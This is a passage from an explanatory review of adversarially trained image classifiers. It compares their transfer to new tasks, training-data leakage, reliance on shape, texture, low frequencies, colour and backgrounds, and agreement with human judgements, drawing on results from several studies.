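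*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) found that changing the loss used in the search, and so the measure of similarity, can also lead to very different conclusions about how closely the differences a network ignores match those people ignore.

### Transfer to new tasks

If a robust network's representation holds details that its own task does not need, those details might help with another task. Terzi and colleagues adapted two ResNet-50 networks to other datasets. One was trained normally, and the other was a robust network that Ilyas and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with an l-2 budget of 3. In one version they retrained only the final linear layer and the normalisation layer before it, and in another they retrained the whole network. The table gives clean accuracy.

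| New task | Final layer, normal | Final layer, robust | Whole network, normal | Whole network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 50.5% | 76.9% | 96.5% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.5% | 77.9% | 85.5% | 87.3% |
| Aircraft models | 36.7% | 33.8% | 71.3% | 67.2% |
| Bird species | 53.6% | 35.9% | 64.3% | 51.5% |
| Dog breeds | 88.4% | 66.3% | 83.3% | 76.2% |

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern. With only the final layer retrained, the robust network (with a budget of 1) reached 88.1% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 64.2% for the normal one. On ImageNet photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the normal network did better, with 84% against 80%. Terzi and colleagues conclude that robust features transfer better to tasks very different from the original one, while normal features transfer better to similar tasks.

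The large gap on SVHN comes mostly from how easily a linear layer can use the features. In a third version, Terzi and colleagues also retrained the batch normalisation layers throughout the network, which changes only the scale and offset of each filter's output. Accuracy rose to 91.3% for the normal network and 92.2% for the robust one, leaving a gap of only 0.9 points. The normal network's filters already detected nearly everything needed to recognise house numbers, but their outputs had to be rescaled and shifted before a linear layer could use them well.

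Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found a broader advantage. They adapted ImageNet networks to 12 datasets and chose the best training budget for each. When they retrained only a linear classifier, the robust networks had higher average accuracy than the normal ones on all 12. The gain was 21 points on CIFAR-100 and 14 on CIFAR-10, but less than half a point on three of the others. When they retrained the whole network, the largest gain was 3 points, and the normal networks were very slightly more accurate on two datasets.

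On aircraft models, the robust network was 5.7 points ahead in these experiments but 2.9 points behind in those of Terzi and colleagues. The choice of budget probably explains much of the difference. Salman and colleagues found that budgets of 3 and 1 were best for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but budgets about ten times smaller tended to work better for the other datasets. A network trained with such a small budget is not very robust. Trying several budgets also gave the robust networks more chances to score higher, although the researchers chose the budget with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another.

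Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget, ε, depends on how fine the details distinguishing the classes are. If two classes differ only by a change smaller than ε, training teaches the network to ignore that change. Enlarging a 32-by-32 image to ImageNet size spreads each original pixel over many new ones, which increases the l-2 distance between classes. When the researchers shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 and then enlarged them, the budget's effect on every dataset looked like its effect on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

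This is another possible explanation for the pattern that Terzi and colleagues attribute to the distance between tasks. Their distant tasks, such as SVHN and MNIST, all have tiny images with coarse differences between classes, while the similar ones need fine detail. The losses on birds and dogs suggest that adversarial training at a budget of 3 kept a linear classifier from using such detail. Retraining the whole network recovered only part of it.

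Robustness also partly carries over to new tasks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that networks more vulnerable on ImageNet also tended to be more vulnerable after researchers trained a linear classifier on their features for a new task. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) concluded that robustness on a new task requires robust pre-training. Terzi and colleagues argue that any linear classifier on robust features must be robust, because it cannot increase the Fisher information. Their argument depends on the imaginary noise in the features. Without that noise, a classifier with large weights can turn a small change in the features into a change of class.

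### Leakage of training data

Terzi and colleagues also claim that adversarial training reduces the information the weights hold about the training set, but privacy research seems to suggest the opposite. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested membership inference, which means trying to work out whether a given image was in the training set. All six robust training methods it examined made membership inference easier than normal training did. *Robust or Private?* (2019) also concluded that adversarial training makes models more vulnerable to privacy attacks.

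Robust overfitting can account for much of this. The CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues trained against PGD resisted attacks on 93.5% of its training images but only 43.5% of test images. Given an equal mix of both, someone who guessed "training image" whenever the network resisted the attack would be right 75% of the time. If they guessed it whenever the network classified the clean image correctly, they would be right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for a normal network that fits all its training images and classifies 93.8% of test images correctly. The privacy study also found that leakage depended on how well robustness carried over to new images, the perturbation budget and the network's capacity.

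These results concern what the weights reveal about training images, so they do not show that a robust network extracts more from a new image, but they do cast doubt on the claim about the weights. In the formula that Terzi and colleagues use, the information about the training set depends on the Fisher information of the weights and on how far the trained weights move when the training set changes. They measured only the Fisher information. The stability bounds of Xiao, Fan and colleagues allow adversarially trained weights to move further than normally trained ones when a single image changes. The weights could therefore hold more information about individual training images even if their Fisher information falls.

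## Do adversarially trained networks rely on shape rather than texture?

Adversarial training makes convolutional networks depend less on fine texture and more on outlines and other coarse structure. The networks also depend more on colour and often on the background, so "shape" only partly describes what they use. Robust ImageNet classifiers still categorise some images very differently from people.

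### Texture bias in normal networks

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as fur, and shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. To find out whether networks use shape or texture, they made 1,280 images in which the two disagree, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made these images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another.

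People and four normally trained networks sorted these images into 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

Networks can do well on ImageNet without learning whole shapes. A version of ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. It classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, which suggests that the bias toward texture depends heavily on the training data.

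The test may exaggerate the difference between networks and people. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture carried colours and fragments of outlines, and covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

### Three ways to alter an image

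Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether adversarial training shifts networks towards shape. They altered test images in three ways, none of which the networks had met in training:

- **Stylising** repaints the image in the style of a random painting. It replaces most of the texture and keeps the overall shape.
- **Saturation** pushes pixel values towards 0 or 1. It removes gradual shading and keeps strong contours.
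- **Patch-shuffling** cuts the image into a grid of k × k patches and rearranges them at random. It breaks up the shape and keeps the texture inside each patch.

At saturation level p, a pixel value v between 0 and 1 becomes

sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

Level 2 leaves the image unchanged. At level 8, a pixel of 0.6 becomes about 0.83, because 2v − 1 is 0.2 and the fourth root of 0.2 is 0.67. At level 1,024, the same pixel becomes 0.998, so each colour channel is almost purely black and white. Levels below 2 lower the contrast, so at level 1 a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.52.

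### Accuracy on the altered images

Zhang and Zhu trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of 64-by-64 images) and Caltech-256 (about 30,600 larger photographs in 257 categories). For each dataset, they trained one network normally and nine adversarially, with different attacks and budgets. They also trained an underfitted control network on clean images, so that its clean accuracy was closer to the robust networks'.

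The table compares the control with normal training and with PGD training at 8/255. Except for clean accuracy, each figure is the share of images the network originally classified correctly that it still classified correctly after they were altered. Saturation is at level 1,024.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Stylised | Saturated | Shuffled, 2 × 2 | Shuffled, 4 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
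| Caltech-256, normal | 83.3% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 84.8% | 51.5% |
| Caltech-256, underfitted | 69.0% | 9.8% | 23.1% | 75.6% | 33.4% |
| Caltech-256, adversarial | 66.4% | 19.8% | 51.9% | 58.1% | 20.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, normal | 72.0% | 7.3% | 1.9% | 66.7% | 24.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, underfitted | 60.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 59.2% | 23.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial | 54.4% | 18.8% | 34.0% | 41.1% | 16.1% |

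The adversarially trained networks did better when texture was missing and worse when shape was broken, as the shape explanation predicts. With an 8 × 8 grid, every network did badly.

The saturation result is the strongest of the three. The robust networks scored far higher than the other two on both datasets, and their lead grew with the training budget. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network scored 64.6%, compared with 31.1% for the normally trained one.

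The stylising result is less consistent. The robust network had a clear advantage on Tiny ImageNet, but on Caltech-256 it was only 3 points ahead of the normal one, and its score covers a smaller and probably easier set of images. The normal network classified 14.0% of all test images correctly both before and after stylising, compared with 13.1% for the robust network. Training with a budget of only 1/255 gave a better score (22.1%) than training at 8/255, so greater robustness did not make the network more resistant to stylising.

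Part of the robust network's drop under patch-shuffling comes from its lower accuracy in general. On Caltech-256 with a 4 × 4 grid, the underfitted network, which had no adversarial training, scored 18 points below the normal one, and the robust network scored another 13 points lower. Shuffling also creates false edges where patches meet. A network that is sensitive to edges could lose accuracy because of them even if it never used the shape of the whole object.

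Zhang and Zhu's low-contrast results fit the shape explanation less well, because a robust network apparently needs outlines to be strong as well as present. Saturation level 1 leaves the outlines in place but makes them fainter. At that level on CIFAR-10, the normal network kept 91.0% of its correct answers, the underfitted one 87.7% and the robust one 81.0%.

### Sensitivity maps

Zhang and Zhu also mapped which pixels most affect each network's answer. Their main method, SmoothGrad, makes 100 copies of an image with random noise added to each, computes the slope of the class's log probability with respect to every pixel in each copy, and averages the results. The maps of the adversarially trained networks were sparse and followed the contours of objects, even in stylised images, while those of the normal networks were noisy and followed the contours much less closely.

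These maps show where a small change to the image would alter the network's answer. Adversarial training directly reduces this sensitivity, so cleaner maps are partly just another sign of robustness. The maps also don't show whether the network combines the contours into a whole shape or treats each piece separately.

How the maps change also depends on which attack the network learns to resist. Zhang and Zhu trained another network against attacks that bend the image slightly instead of changing pixel values. It resisted PGD no better than a normal network, and its maps looked more like a normal network's than like those of a PGD-trained one.

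### Information under distortion

Zhang and colleagues, whose 2022 estimates suggested that robust networks extract less information, used the same two distortions to study which kind of information each network extracts. For small WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, they distorted the test images by increasing amounts and estimated how much information each layer contained about the image and the label.

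In the adversarially trained networks, the last layer's estimated information about both the image and the label fell as the patches became smaller, but only slightly as saturation rose. In the normal networks, the last layer's estimated information about the image was lower under strong saturation than under patch-shuffling, while its information about the label followed no simple pattern. Zhang and colleagues concluded that normal networks rely more on texture and adversarially trained networks rely more on shape.

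They also acknowledge that each distortion damages both shape and texture cues. Cutting an image into small patches breaks up textures too, and strong saturation can erase outlines. The problem is worst on CIFAR-10, where an 8 × 8 grid leaves patches only 4 pixels wide. Zhang and Zhu had left CIFAR-10 out of their shuffling test because its resolution is too low.

Saturation can even strengthen faint texture. At level 8, two neighbouring pixels of 0.49 and 0.51 become 0.31 and 0.69, so barely visible grain in a mid-grey area turns into a bold pattern. A normal network might therefore fail on saturated images because the distortion added texture rather than removing it.

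The estimates depend on the distances between outputs, so a lower value at the last layer may only mean that the network's predictions had become less certain. The experiment therefore adds little to Zhang and Zhu's accuracy results, which measure the effect of the same distortions more directly.

### Local shape

The contrast between texture and shape also does not distinguish whole outlines from small parts, such as an ear or a wheel. Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy networks and people kept. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges.

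| | Texture smoothed | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | | | 62% |
| People | | | 76% |

If the basic ResNet-50 had relied mostly on texture, smoothing should have done the most damage and shuffling much less. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The usual account is that adversarial training turns a texture-based network into a shape-based one. None of these comparisons involved adversarial training, but they cast doubt on whether the network is texture-based to begin with.

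Their evidence also has weaknesses. They chose most of the images because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence. When they checked the side effects of each distortion, they found that 6 × 6 shuffling cut their measure of shape to 18% of its original value without reducing their measure of texture. But the texture measure combines local variance and fine-detail energy, which hardly change when patches move, so a texture that can only be recognised over an area larger than one patch could become unrecognisable and still score 100%.

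### Coarse and fine detail

Zhang and Zhu also filtered the Caltech-256 test images to keep only low spatial frequencies, which are gradual changes across the picture, or only high ones, which are fine detail and sharp transitions. They again measured the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

| Training | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15.8% | 16.5% |
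| Underfitted | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Adversarial | 71.1% | 3.6% |

This difference is larger than any in the shape and texture tests, and the underfitted control rules out low accuracy as the cause. The explanation is that fine detail in photographs usually has much weaker contrast than coarse structure, so an attack that can change each pixel by only a few brightness steps can overwrite the fine detail first.

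Zhang and Zhu treat the result as further evidence for shape, arguing that textures are mostly high-frequency and contours mostly low-frequency. This correspondence is only approximate, because a sharp contour contains high frequencies and a tiger's stripes contain low ones. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on repainted photographs. It chose shape far more often than a normal network and coped better with almost every kind of distortion, but it did worse on blurred images. A preference for shape and a reliance on low frequencies are therefore separate properties, and adversarial training has a much clearer effect on the second.

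### Filters and feature maps

The learned weights differ too. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared the 3-by-3 filters of 71 robust networks from RobustBench with those of normally trained networks of the same architectures. Among the normal filters, 67% of the variation lay along a single pattern, while the robust filters varied more evenly across several patterns. Fewer of the robust filters had weights close to zero, and the groups of filters within a layer overlapped less.

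The change was particularly clear in the first layer, where normal networks learned a varied set of filters, while nearly all the robust networks had many filters that used only the central pixel and added up its colour channels. With a ReLU after it, such a filter can act as a threshold that blocks small changes, much like the filters in the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Gavrikov and Keuper compared the filters' outputs for a clean and an attacked image and found that the perturbation had disappeared from parts of the picture.

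These filters detect neither shape nor texture, since they process one pixel at a time. They help explain how a network removes faint detail, but not what it does with the rest. The difference between robust and normal filters was much smaller on harder datasets. Gavrikov and Keuper's measure of divergence was 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and only 0.01 for ImageNet. They suspect this is partly because the ImageNet networks had fewer filters and were less robust. The ImageNet figure also leaves out the first layer, whose filters are larger than 3 by 3.

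More varied filters can still produce similar outputs. In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) found that robust networks had more feature maps (the outputs of each filter across the image) that were almost identical to one another. Robust networks also had more maps that were active nearly everywhere for every image in the dataset. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so these maps make the network behave more like a linear function. Carletti and colleagues suggest that the resulting loss of capacity pushes robust networks towards simple features, such as colour.

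### Colour

Carletti and colleagues tested networks on images in which every pixel had been replaced with the image's average colour, which removes all shape and texture. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained ResNet-18 classified 8.0% of these images correctly, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. A network trained adversarially with an l-2 budget of 2 classified 17.6% correctly. On ImageNet, adversarial training with a budget of 5 raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.26% to 0.43%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

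These accuracies are low, so average colour alone is only a minor cue. But a second test showed that changing it can considerably reduce accuracy. Carletti and colleagues drew a 5-pixel coloured border around ImageNet photographs, covering less than 9% of the picture and leaving the object's shape intact. Accuracy fell more than twice as much for robust networks as for normal ones.

The last layer also affects which cues a network uses. Carletti and colleagues retrained only that layer of the same CIFAR-10 network on clean images. Accuracy on clean images rose from 64.4% to 72.2%, while accuracy under attack fell from 33.4% to 20.4%. The earlier layers had kept some useful but fragile information that the original classifier did not use. This supports Terzi and colleagues' distinction between the information a representation contains and the information the classifier uses.

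### Backgrounds and other spurious cues

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarially trained networks often depend more on spurious cues than normally trained ones. A spurious cue, such as water behind a duck, predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the object. If adversarial training taught networks to recognise objects by their shape, they should depend less on such cues.

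They tested 20 ResNets trained adversarially on ImageNet, half with l-2 budgets and half with l-infinity budgets, on five benchmarks:

- **ImageNet-9** places objects on new backgrounds. Nine of the ten l-2 networks, but only five of the ten l-infinity ones, lost more accuracy than normal networks when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. For a ResNet-50 with an l-2 budget of 5, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% after normal training.
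- **Waterbirds** places land birds and water birds on land or water. With a newly trained last layer, all ten l-2 networks and six of the l-infinity ones had a larger gap than normal networks between birds on their usual background and birds on the other one.
- **RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M** allow researchers to add noise to the object or to its surroundings. On both, larger l-2 budgets made networks relatively less sensitive to the object. Larger l-infinity budgets did so only on RIVAL10.
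- **ObjectNet** contains household objects photographed in unusual positions and places. Robust networks lost more accuracy on it than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. They showed no such extra loss on images with noise or blur, which leave the link between object and background intact.

A linear example shows why the type of budget matters. Suppose a background feature nearly always has the same value as the object feature that determines the answer. A model makes almost the same predictions whether it puts a weight of 1 on the object feature alone or a weight of 0.5 on each feature. An l-2 attack of size ε can shift the first model's prediction by ε but the second's by only 0.71ε, so sharing the weight with the background makes the model more robust.

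An l-infinity attack shifts the prediction by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 for both models, so sharing the weight between the features doesn't reduce the shift. But if the background feature varies over a range three times as large, a weight of one third on that feature alone is enough, and the shift falls to ε/3. So under an l-infinity budget, a model gains from using the background only when the background signal is stronger than the object's.

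Moayeri and colleagues also showed that a spurious cue can make a network more robust. They tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green according to class and trained networks on the tinted images. The better the tint predicted the class, the more accurately the networks classified attacked test images with the same tints.

The benchmarks may overstate how much adversarial training directly increases reliance on backgrounds. In the transfer experiments of Terzi and colleagues, a linear classifier recognised bird species much less accurately from robust features than from normal ones. A network that extracts less information about a bird has to rely more on the background. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects. Even so, the robust networks did not rely on shape strongly enough to make up for a misleading background.

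### Agreement with people

If robust networks recognised objects by shape, as people do, they should usually agree with people about unusual images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L), all adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255.

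The experiment had three steps:

1. Choose two of the classifiers and two of eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car".
2. Search the inputs of an image generator for a picture that one classifier confidently assigns to the first class and the other to the second. The generator had learned from ImageNet, so its pictures contained object-like forms instead of meaningless noise.
3. Show the picture to ten people and ask which of the two classes it belongs to.

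This produced 1,008 pictures, which 60 participants judged. On the pictures designed to target it, each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Even on pictures that all ten people classified the same way, the classifiers agreed with them only close to 50% of the time.

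The average score over all four classifiers has to be 50% by design, because the two targeted classifiers always give opposite answers and a person agrees with exactly one of them. The result is still informative because none of the four stood out. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a classifier with the same category boundaries as people would have scored about 86%, and the others would then have scored well below 50%.

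Comparing a classifier with people is fairer on pictures that were not made to target it. When each of the four classifiers was tested on pictures made to divide the other three, they agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 additional robust classifiers from RobustBench. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust classifiers did not agree with people more often.

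The pictures were deliberately unusual, so we can infer little about ordinary photographs from these figures. The study also included no normally trained networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training made the classifiers more or less like people. Earlier work that Reznik and colleagues cite suggests that it made them more like people. When researchers made MNIST and CIFAR-10 images on which a robust and a normal network disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one.

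### How far "shape" describes the change

Adversarial training seems to favour patterns that are large or strong enough to survive the attack. These include bold outlines, but also blocks of colour and familiar backgrounds. This explains why robust networks do so well on low frequencies and have trouble with faint outlines. A preference for shape would explain neither result. It also fits the results on stylised and saturated images, because both alterations preserve bold outlines.

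"Shape" therefore describes what these networks rely on reasonably well when the object's outline is the strongest pattern in the picture, but is misleading otherwise. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment of Geirhos and colleagues while controlling the strength of each cue. Given a faint outline of a horse filled with bold zebra stripes, a network that relies on shape should classify the image as a horse, while one that relies on strong patterns should classify it as a zebra.
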